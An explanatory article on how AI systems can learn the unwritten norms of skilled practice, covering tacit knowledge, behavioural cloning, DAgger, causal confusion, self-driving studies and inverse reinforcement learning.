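# How AI Systems Learn the Unwritten Norms of Competent Practice

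## What unwritten norms of competent practice are, and why specifications leave them out

Unwritten norms of competent practice are conventions that skilled people in a field follow and expect of one another, though no rulebook states them. They matter for AI systems, which now drive cars, advise on medical treatment and write software, because the written rules for such work cover only part of doing it well. Researchers therefore ask whether a machine can learn the rest from what people do, how they correct each other and what they judge acceptable. They also ask how to check that it has.

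Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow street with a solid centre line, which the local traffic code forbids drivers to cross. The driver behind the van checks for oncoming traffic, crosses the line, passes slowly and moves back. Most people would call this good driving, and would think poorly of someone who waited behind the van for half an hour.

A doctor sees a frail 88-year-old patient whose blood pressure is above the guideline's target. The guideline recommends adding a drug, but the doctor doesn't, because lower blood pressure could cause a fall, and a broken hip would probably harm this patient more than the high blood pressure will.

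A programmer who needs to convert some dates could write ten new lines of code that would pass every test. Instead, the programmer searches the project, finds the helper function that the rest of the code already uses, and calls it. No document requires this, but the project's maintainers might well reject the ten new lines.

A specification is a written statement of what a worker or a system must do, such as a rulebook, a guideline, a set of software tests or an instruction. An unwritten norm can relate to it in three ways. The norm can add something the specification doesn't cover, as in the programmer's case. It can also supply a condition that the specification depends on. For example, the drafters of the rule that drivers must wait for green took for granted that the signal works, so a driver who has waited ten minutes at an empty junction has to treat the light as broken and cross with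 care. Such a rule does its job only among people who can tell when it has stopped applying. Finally, the norm can contradict the letter of a rule that plainly applies, as with the van, where the line is in good order and competent drivers still break the rule.

In the doctor's case, whether the norm contradicts the guideline depends on the guideline's wording. If the guideline is written for typical patients and leaves the others to clinical judgement, it presupposes the norm, but if it sets one target for everybody, the norm contradicts it.

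These relations between norms and rules make different demands on a system. If the rule doesn't cover a case, the system can follow the norm without breaking the rule. If the rule presupposes a norm, the system has to notice when an unwritten condition isn't met. And if the norm contradicts the rule, a system that has learned the norm perfectly will look faulty to an auditor who knows only the rulebook.

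A longer rulebook would not be enough either, because norms, too, have a letter and a spirit. "Cross the line to pass a stopped van" is bad advice if a police officer has stopped the van, or if it is the last vehicle in a queue at a level crossing. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, say that rigid interpretation often misses this spirit. They conclude that purely data-driven techniques are inadequate for robots that deal with people in real time, and that a norm-learning robot also needs common-sense inference. They argue from illustrative scenarios, so it would take experiments to establish how far data alone can go.

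### What happens when people follow only the rules

A work-to-rule, in which employees do what the rules require and nothing more, is close to an experiment on how much an organisation depends on norms outside its specification. In July 1968, the union of American air traffic controllers, formed that year, started one called Operation Air Safety. The union slowed traffic by adhering rigidly to archaic work rules and procedures, according to the ABA Journal article *August 5, 1981*.

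Other disputes show each of the three relations. Austrian postal workers normally accept an item without weighing it if it is obviously not too heavy, which contradicts a rule that they weigh everything. During a dispute they weighed every item, and by the second day the office was crammed with unweighed mail. French railway staff were legally required to make sure that the bridges on their route were safe, and to consult the rest of the crew if in doubt. That law presupposes a norm about how much doubt is reasonable on an ordinary day. In a dispute the staff inspected every bridge and consulted colleagues about each one, and the trains ran late. British postal workers used to arrive an hour before their official start. No rule covered the extra hour, and in a dispute they stopped coming early.

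These episodes show that a person can satisfy every written rule and still cripple the service. A machine given only the rules could do the same without any grievance. The episodes do not measure how much harm literal compliance in good faith would do, because workers in a dispute choose the most damaging reading of the rules.

### Why nobody can simply write the norms down

Drafters could write down more than they do. A line of twentieth-century philosophy holds that something would always stay outside the text.

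In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because the opponent may not think of the right maxim at the right moment, see that it fits, or see how to use it. Adding a maxim about when to use the others does not help, because the opponent has to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case, and that the ability to apply rules cannot consist of more rules.

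Philosophers still dispute this. Intellectualists, who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, reply that the regress starts only if using knowledge always takes a further intelligent act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's counterexample of a person who turns a doorknob automatically when leaving a room. That person uses the knowledge that the knob opens the door without stopping to think about it.

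Intellectualists have a harder time explaining away the chess player and the learner at a swimming pool. An instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells the learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes it but may still drown. Many intellectualists reply that knowing how to swim requires knowing this fact in a distinctively practical way. Carlotta Pavese models this practical way of knowing on a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already carry out. Critics find the notion obscure or suspect that it presupposes know-how. For anyone writing a specification, intellectualists and their opponents reach similar conclusions, since on both views a sentence can guide only a reader who already has certain abilities.

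Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* that if following a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would be another rule that needed interpreting. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that consists in acting on it. In the traffic code, for example, it may be unclear whether "stopped vehicle" includes a bus at a bus stop or a car waiting to turn. A drafter can add a definition, but the definition will have doubtful cases of its own.

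### Tacit knowledge, of the body and of the group

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called such abilities tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on the concept, starts from Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. The essay points out that the remark leaves unclear whether people cannot tell everything they know at once or cannot ever tell it.

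Polanyi's other well-known case is the bicycle. A rider who leans at an angle α while travelling at speed v stays up by steering a curve whose radius r obeys

r ∝ v² / α

No human rides by this formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might. Words and symbols can therefore describe the task, even though they do not describe how the rider does it.

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held by a society, like the rules of a language. Cyclists also draw on it to get through traffic, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book. The norms of competent practice are largely collective, but many are relational. For example, "Use the helper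 function we already have" is easy to write in a guide for contributors once someone thinks of it. Researchers have begun to measure how much of an expert standard can be written down this way.

Some of Collins's evidence comes from laser physics. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which already worked in the United States. Every scientist who succeeded had got a crucial part of what they needed from personal contact rather than written sources. For example, a particular lead had to be short to keep its inductance low. The scientists made it short because they copied existing designs, without necessarily knowing that its length mattered.

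*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that getting the length of the lead right by copying hardly counts as knowledge, since nobody was sensitive to the length. The same objection applies to machines that learn by copying people. Such a machine can have behaved correctly in every case so far and still contain nothing that would change its behaviour if the reason for that behaviour went away.

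Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Whether they can have tacit knowledge depends partly on how the term is defined. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, in which tacit knowledge consists of rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behaviour. The paper argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in this sense.

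Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, are sceptical for a different reason. They revisit a 2014 study in which physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The physicists relied largely on an understanding built up through mostly spoken discussion within closed groups of experts, which language models cannot or do not currently access. Both claims can be true, since one concerns what a network can store and the other what reaches it. The point about access applies most to norms that people pass on in conversation. It applies less where practice leaves a record, such as code comments or car logs.

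### Explicit norms, implicit norms and sanctions

Plenty of behaviour is common in a group without being expected of anyone, so a learner also needs some way to tell a norm from a mere regularity. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats a person as something like a language model, completing the pattern of what someone of this kind does in a situation of this kind. It defines a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, so changing the precedents in their memory changes the behaviour.

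A sanction is a signal of social approval or disapproval that changes what people are likely to do. Suppose someone is more likely to do a′ than a. If seeing a colleague frown at a′ makes that person more likely to do a than a′, the frown was a sanction. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared and itself conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. On this account, onlookers learn as much from a sanction as its target does, so a newcomer can learn a workplace's norms without breaking any of them.

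Leibo and colleagues then separate explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, which people can state precisely, from implicit norms, which they cannot. The proper distance to stand from someone in conversation is an implicit norm, because people from the same culture agree on who is standing too close but cannot give a consistent rule. Explicit norms work when a person calls them to mind, while implicit norms are built by repetition into the network that completes the patterns. When the two conflict, people tend to follow the implicit norm. An explicit norm can still be unwritten. Anyone on the project could state the programmers' norm about helper functions, yet it may not appear in any document.

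The theory assumes that human minds work somewhat like language models, so it is not independent evidence that language models learn norms the way people do. Its concepts are still useful, especially the idea that disapproval provides information that behaviour alone does not.

### From expert systems to learning from examples

AI developers ran into this problem in the 1980s when they built expert systems. These programs reasoned from facts to conclusions using knowledge that programmers had drawn out of human experts, and they could diagnose infections or configure complex equipment. Extracting this knowledge proved so hard that researchers named the difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In *Knowledge Acquisition*, Tom Gruber calls it the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous.

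The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle was permanent. *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, in ACM Ubiquity, explains his argument that experts cannot say what rules they follow, if any, so nobody can write those rules into a machine. He also thought that even machines that adjust themselves through feedback would not reach expert behaviour, because expertise is too deeply embodied.

That addition has not held up well. Once labelled pictures, recordings and texts became plentiful, machines learned to recognise faces and speech from examples, without anyone stating the rules. A column in Communications of the ACM describes this as a shift from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge. A machine may be able to learn a rule from what an expert does, even if the expert cannot state it.

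The same column argues that the field then went too far. It reports that practitioners turn standard operating procedures into data so that a system can relearn the procedures from that data, like a new employee who learns by watching everyone instead of reading the manual. It also cites a commercially approved melanoma detection system that was easily misled by surgical ink markings beside harmless moles. Doctors presumably mark the moles that worry them, so a marking indicates their suspicion but is not itself a sign of disease.

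In his thesis, published as a book in 1989, Gruber had a machine watch an expert complete a task and then ask for the reasons behind each decision. One program asked a cardiac surgeon how to order tests and interventions to keep risk low. Most later systems watched experts without asking for their reasons.

### Justified deviations and bad habits

A system that learns by watching is trained on demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task. A driving demonstration might include camera footage and the movements of the wheel and pedals. The system learns a policy, which maps situations to actions. A reward is a number that scores how well the task is going. Designers can write the reward themselves, or the system can try to infer which reward the demonstrator seemed to be pursuing.

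A year of one driver's demonstrations might show the driver crossing solid lines to pass stopped vans and, like many people, following other cars too closely on the motorway. Crossing the line is a justified deviation, meaning that it breaks the letter of a rule but competent practitioners would defend it in that situation. British law on self-driving vehicles uses a similar standard, the careful and competent driver. Following too closely is a bad habit, a common departure that practitioners would not defend on reflection.

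A bad habit and a justified deviation look the same in a driving record, because in both cases the rule required one action and the driver took another. Counting cases does not tell them apart, since a bad habit can be more common than a justified deviation. Outcomes help little because nearly every mile of tailgating ends without a crash.

Air traffic control offers two real examples of departing from written procedure. Controllers ordinarily kept planes moving by not insisting on archaic procedures, which is why the slowdown of 1968 worked. *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, in Dollars & Sense, describes another departure. When traffic piled up, a supervisor would tell controllers to "get more tin" on the ground and then turn away. The unspoken order was to let planes land closer together than federal safety rules allowed, and if an accident followed, the controllers took the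 blame. On most days, both departures would appear in a log as a breach of procedure followed by a safe landing.

Sanctions do not reliably distinguish such cases. The supervisor's pressure encouraged the dangerous practice, so a learner guided by approval would have learned to crowd the runway. Asking practitioners to defend what they do works better, but Leibo and colleagues point out that people often make up their reasons afterwards, and offer flimsy ones when they expect no pushback. Competent people may also disagree. The British postal workers who came in early also carried bags heavier than the safety guidelines allowed and made deliveries in their own uninsured cars, and their colleagues might not all have defended that.

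A policy learned only from the record cannot represent the distinction. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents with explicit statements of what they must and must not do can point to a norm when they justify an action, even where two norms conflict. An agent that has learned its norms implicitly can represent only which action to choose. It would treat crossing the line and tailgating the same way, and a designer who scored it by its resemblance to the human driver would give it full marks for both.

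## Copying expert behaviour: how imitation learning works and where it fails

The most direct way to turn demonstrations into a policy is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict what the person did in each situation. The training data consists of pairs, each containing a situation s and the action a that the person took. In driving, s might be the camera images and the car's speed at one moment, and a might be a turn of the steering wheel. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ that gives each available action a probability π_θ(a | s) in a given situation.

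A loss function scores how badly the network predicted the driver. A common choice is the log loss, summed over all the pairs:

L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

Each training pair consists of a recorded situation and what the driver did in it. The pair adds to a total loss by the negative natural log of the probability the network gave to the driver's action. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, in small steps that lower the total. Developers then check the policy's predictions on recordings they held back from training. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau used this approach to build ALVINN, a small neural network that followed a road using camera and laser range data.

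The loss compares the network's predictions with what the recorded experts did, rather than with a rulebook. If most of the recorded drivers crossed the solid line to pass a stopped van, a network that predicts waiting will have a high loss on those recordings, and training will push it towards crossing. The network can learn this norm even if nobody has named or noticed it. IEEE's *Imitation learning* gives driving, surgical manipulation and dexterous grasping as tasks where acceptable behaviour is easier to show than to specify in numbers. The policy picks up whatever is common and predictable in the recordings, including bad habits such as tailgating.

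Developers of language models do much the same thing and call it supervised fine-tuning. They collect good answers and train the model to predict each next token, which is a word or part of one. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. For a programming agent, the situation also includes the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. If programmers looked for an existing helper function in enough of the training sessions, the model could learn to do the same, even if none of the sessions contained advice to do so.

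### How small errors add up

A policy cloned from human drivers can predict their actions very well and still drive badly. If it steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the kerb. Good drivers seldom drift, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong too. Another mistake takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings.

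Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let e be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Until its first mistake the policy meets only such situations, so it has T opportunities for a first mistake, each with a probability of about e. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert, is then at most

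T × e × T = eT²

Some tasks really are this unforgiving, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the task or the training.

The remedy in the same paper is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with an ordinary cloned policy and lets that policy act. The expert then goes through the situations the policy got itself into and labels each one with the action the expert would have taken. Those labelled situations join the training data, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. Now the error rate e describes the situations that the learner itself reaches. If u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the extra cost is at most

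u × e × T

With e = 0.0001 and T = 1000, the bound for cloning is 0.0001 × 1000² = 100. The policy has about a 10% chance of making at least one mistake, but one mistake could ruin up to a thousand steps. With u = 1, the bound for a policy trained on the situations it reaches itself is 0.0001 × 1000 = 0.1.

This comparison assumes u = 1, meaning that a mistake adds at most one bad step. If the car can go over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is also 100. The two error rates also refer to different situations, and an error rate of 0.0001 may be much harder to reach in the odd positions that a half-trained policy gets into. DAgger's formal guarantee applies to the best policy found over many rounds, up to a small added constant, and it requires the loss to be strongly convex, which is generally not the case for deep neural networks.

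The problem appeared in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that karts can fall off. Extra laps by a human player did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In a test on Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away and so never showed what to do right next to one.

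DAgger helps systems learn norms that expert demonstrations rarely show. Careful drivers, for example, rarely demonstrate how to ease back after getting too close to the car ahead. With DAgger, they specify what to do in that situation. But they have to do so without being in control of the car, and people whose skill is tacit may answer less well than they would act.

Later theory gives a better guarantee for plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed each demonstration as a whole instead of step by step. They found that with the log loss and a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert need only grow in proportion to T. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters would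 reproduce the expert exactly. Under these conditions, asking the expert for more labels brings no general improvement. If the expert's choices are partly random, the T² penalty can return, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

Foster and colleagues also tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not widen the gap between the learner and the expert. Text-generation experiments gave largely the same result, with some complications.

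Human practitioners often don't meet these conditions. Two competent drivers will handle the same van differently. A doctor may act on something that isn't in the record, such as how unsteadily the patient walked into the room. In that case, a policy given only the record can't reproduce the doctor's decisions exactly.

### Copying a cue instead of a reason

Cloning also has a problem that accuracy on recorded data doesn't reveal. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car brakes, and the network now has to do the braking. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to base its braking on whether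 there is a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy bases its actions on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on the reason for it. For example, a driving policy may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, although the light comes on because the driver is braking. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action on the screen in the video game Pong. A network trained with this display predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but played worse.

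An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues showed the same pattern. They trained two driving policies in the game Grand Theft Auto V, one that could see where the car had just been and one that could not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy with the history did worse on every driving measure.

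*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this called the inertia problem. In recordings, a stationary car, such as one at a red light, nearly always stays still for the next moment. The cloned policies learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped and then failed to start again. The share of test drives that ended this way rose as the training data grew. In most conditions, 10 hours of demonstrations produced better driving than 100. Bad examples cannot be the explanation, because the demonstrator was a program that always obeyed the traffic rules. However, the data came from one small simulated town, where extra hours added little variety. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image helped but did not solve the problem.

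Repeating the previous action is a common failure, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Researchers were still working on causal confusion in 2025, when *GABRIL* used records of where people look to steer the network towards the parts of the scene that matter.

Causal confusion matters a great deal for norms, because a norm is only useful to someone who can tell when it applies. Suppose that most vans in the recordings had their hazard lights on. A policy might learn to cross the line whenever it sees hazard lights, including behind a slow tractor on a blind bend. More recordings of the same kind would not settle which features the expert responds to. With n features in view, there are 2ⁿ hypotheses. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover all of them, then chose between them by questioning the expert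 or by letting the candidate policies act and scoring the results.

Another approach gives the learner some indication of the demonstrator's purpose. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes systems that first predict a plausible future state, then use it to choose an action. Even a rough prediction makes the choice of action less ambiguous, and these systems need much less data than plain behaviour cloning.

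### Two experiments at Waymo

Waymo, the self-driving car company, ran into several of these problems when it tried to train a network to imitate its own drivers. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained the network on about 60 days of expert driving, split into some 26 million examples. Its input was a map-like view from above rather than camera images. The view showed lanes, traffic lights and the route, with other road users drawn as boxes. The network's output was the path the car should take next.

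An early version could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, because the recorded slowing predicted the stop. When driving by itself, such a network would never begin to slow. Bansal and colleagues therefore hid the car's past motion in half the examples. They also shifted the recorded car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back. This gave the network practice at recovering without needing an expert to label anything. Some of these altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers added loss terms to penalise that. In half the examples, they dropped the terms that score how closely the network copied the human's positions and speed, and kept only the added terms, one of which still penalised straying from the path the human had taken.

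The effect was clearest in 20 variations of a scene much like the one with the van, in which the simulated car came up behind a parked vehicle. The cloned policy hit the vehicle about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. The full model hit it in 10% of cases and otherwise went round. When the car began off-centre on the approach to a bend, the cloned policy never recovered and the full model always did. Yet the cloned policy predicted the human's path more accurately on 10,000 held-out examples, so choosing between the two by their resemblance to the human driver would have meant picking the worse one.

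The full model also drove a real car. Part of its advantage came from a small, explicitly specified norm, the penalty for overlapping with another vehicle. The model was sometimes too aggressive, for example when trying to pass a slow vehicle.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further and combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Their data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The reward covered only two things, keeping clear of other vehicles and staying on the road, and imitation had to supply everything else. They compared the combination with plain cloning, with reward alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that practises in a simulator until its driving resembles the recordings. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road within a ten-second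 segment. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth of the data:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest 1% of segments. Over all segments, MGAIL travelled farther and failed slightly less often, though the difference in failures was within the variation between runs. So the reward helped mostly where demonstrations were scarce.

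The policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and made slow progress, which suggests that the reward's two written terms left out much of ordinary driving. Adding a reward to imitation may also have weakened something the policy had learned from imitation. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by type, 40 for each method. The car had strayed into another lane or merged badly in seven of the combined method's failures and in none of MGAIL's. The sample is small, and the simulator replayed the other cars from recordings, so they could not make room as real drivers might.

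### What larger datasets changed

By 2022, there was good reason to think that extra demonstrations would stop helping well before a cloned policy drove acceptably. Waymo tested this on a much larger scale in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving to train 84 models of different sizes to predict how the car and other road users would move, then adapted a series of these models to drive in simulation. Failures kept falling as the computing power used in training rose, roughly along a power law, so each doubling of computing power removed a similar fraction of the avoidable failures.

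A drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had. A policy that waited behind the van when the human passed would rightly fail, but so would one that kept to the speed limit where the human had gone much faster. The result therefore shows that larger models reproduce human driving more faithfully when they control the car, but not whether that driving is good. Waymo partly addressed this by using trained safety drivers in the cars that recorded the demonstrations. However, the main training stage also taught the models to predict how other people's vehicles would move, so they learned from whatever habits those drivers had.

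Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA got a less encouraging result in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained networks to predict a car's path directly from camera images, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Predictions improved across the whole range, although the team estimated that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours. In simulated driving, improvement stopped at 256 hours, with the car leaving the road about once per kilometre. Larger networks did not help.

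Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the link between prediction and driving because they compared models of different designs, but this does not explain NVIDIA's plateau, which appeared within a single design. Other differences between the Waymo and NVIDIA studies might explain it. Waymo's models received a processed description of the scene and chose among 128 candidate plans, while NVIDIA's received raw images, had no memory of the past and produced one path. NVIDIA also tested only two motorway scenarios, in a simulator whose images differ from the real ones used in training.

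Some researchers now try to learn more from each hour of recorded driving. The driver's actions contain much less information than the camera footage, so *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) also trains the network to predict how the scene will develop, and reports that this increases the benefit of additional data. Together, these studies have overturned the idea that cloning stops improving with more data, but none of them measured whether a policy follows a convention for the right reason.

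### Why norms are harder to copy than ordinary driving

The loss is an average over the data, and most of the data is uneventful. In NVIDIA's collection, 91.8% of the driving was lane keeping and 3% was lane changes. A police officer waving traffic through a red light might appear once in a hundred thousand examples, so a network can get that case wrong with almost no effect on its average loss. Codevilla and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their policies, which reacted better to common vehicle models and colours than to rare ones.

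Training on harder or rarer examples can reduce failures. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, plain cloning failed on 9.7% of the hardest segments when trained on all the data, and on 5.8% when trained on the hardest tenth. Training on only the hardest hundredth left too little to learn from, and failures rose to 7.7%. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. But somebody has to decide what counts as hard or rare. Waymo's filter looked for likely collisions and near-misses. Pushing into a queue or blocking a junction seldom causes either, so such a filter would tend to miss norms of courtesy.

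Norms that tell people to hold back are also hard to learn by imitation because refraining leaves no visible action. When a doctor decides against a second blood pressure drug, the prescription record looks the same as if the doctor had never considered one. A driver who could overtake near a school but decides not to carries on at the same speed. A cloned policy can learn to carry on too, but the recording does not show that the driver chose not to overtake. Bansal and colleagues make this point about collisions. Their recordings contained none, so the idea of avoiding them was only implicit, and they expected it to generalise badly without the penalty they added. They also removed long stretches where the car stood still, which was sensible, although good drivers do sometimes wait patiently. To recover what a demonstrator avoided, a learner needs some idea of what the demonstrator was trying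 to achieve.

Imitation learning can also fail when experts handle the same situation differently. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left, steering at −1, and half on the right, steering at +1. A network trained to minimise the squared error will output the mean, 0, and the car will hit the obstacle. The same can happen with manners. If some drivers wait behind a van and others pass it briskly, a car that averages the two will creep halfway over the line and block both lanes, which neither group would accept.

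Modern systems largely avoid this by predicting a probability for each option. Baniodeh and colleagues' models can represent yielding and passing as separate plans. NVIDIA's network produces a single path, so it needs a navigation command to specify whether to turn, but that command doesn't specify whether to yield.

A system that keeps the options apart still has to choose one. In the Waymo simulations, it chose the candidate plan closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress. This avoids the absurd compromise, because the chosen plan is always one the model predicted a human driver was likely to follow. But the rule also favours the majority, so if most demonstrators follow other cars too closely, the most typical plan does too, and the careful minority has little influence on what the car does.

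## Inferring the rule behind the behaviour: rewards, constraints and norms

A cloned policy can pass a stopped van as drivers do without representing why they pass it. Three families of methods try to infer the reason. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. Constraint inference assumes the goal is known and infers what the demonstrator treats as forbidden. Norm inference infers a rule that a group shares, and it can use people's reactions to each other as well as their actions. A system that infers the reason correctly may act well in situations that the recordings don't cover.

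### Inferring a reward

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem as finding the reward that someone's behaviour maximises, assuming they act optimally.

Too many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so any recording of a driver is consistent with the hypothesis that the driver cares about nothing. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That gives the learner a definite answer, but it isn't evidence that the demonstrator has that reward.

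Pieter Abbeel and Ng narrowed the search in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time and distance from other cars. The learner then only has to find the weights, and it can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's average on every feature.

People don't always pick the best option, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this by giving every possible course of action ξ a probability:

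P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of that course of action, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible courses of action, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions would match the demonstrator's feature averages. This one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out of them, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

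Suppose a delivery driver can reach a depot by the school road, with a reward of −4, the ring road, with −5, or the river road, with −7. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0009, which add up to about 0.0260. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the probability that the driver takes that route: 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The driver usually takes the school road, quite often the ring road, and seldom the river road.

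In practice the rewards are unknown, so the learner looks for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. If the drivers' routes contain more motorway than the current weights predict, the learner raises the weight on motorways. It stops when the predicted and recorded averages agree. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same formula and fitting method.

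Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, including the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The fitted model predicted unseen trips better than the assumption that drivers take the fastest route. It also gave a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn and road. None of the drivers had to state these penalties, and probably few could have.

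However, the model could only penalise features the researchers had given it. If the drivers customarily avoided schools in the afternoon, but no feature recorded where the schools were, the custom would have looked like random variation.

Developers of language models have adopted the method for tasks where a reward is difficult to write, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains one network to tell experts' written reasoning from a language model's, and trains the model to get a better score from that network. In most settings, on questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, this adversarial method beat supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the experts' reasoning. The learned reward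 could also rank candidate answers and find the step where a piece of reasoning went wrong.

Those questions have right answers, so the researchers could check that the reward was tracking something useful. The same check would be harder for an unwritten norm. A network that learns to recognise expert work can use any feature that distinguishes it from other work, and some of those features may be the experts' bad habits.

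### Inferring a prohibition

Some norms are awkward to express as rewards. A driver who refuses to pass a school when the children are coming out usually isn't weighing their safety against two minutes of journey time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such a norm as a prohibition. They assume the designer already knows the goal, such as a short trip, and look for the prohibition that best explains why experts' behaviour differs from what the goal alone predicts.

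Suppose there are recordings of ten afternoon trips to the depot, and none of them used the school road. Without a prohibition, each trip had a probability of 0.295 of avoiding it, so the probability that all ten did is

0.295¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million. If the school road is forbidden, its absence is certain, and the other two routes share its probability between them. Adding the prohibition therefore makes the ten trips about 200,000 times more likely.

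Scobee and Sastry's algorithm makes this comparison for every candidate prohibition. It adds up the probability of the courses of action each candidate would rule out, then chooses the candidate with the largest total, excluding any that would rule out a demonstration. It recalculates and repeats the process until another prohibition would barely improve the fit.

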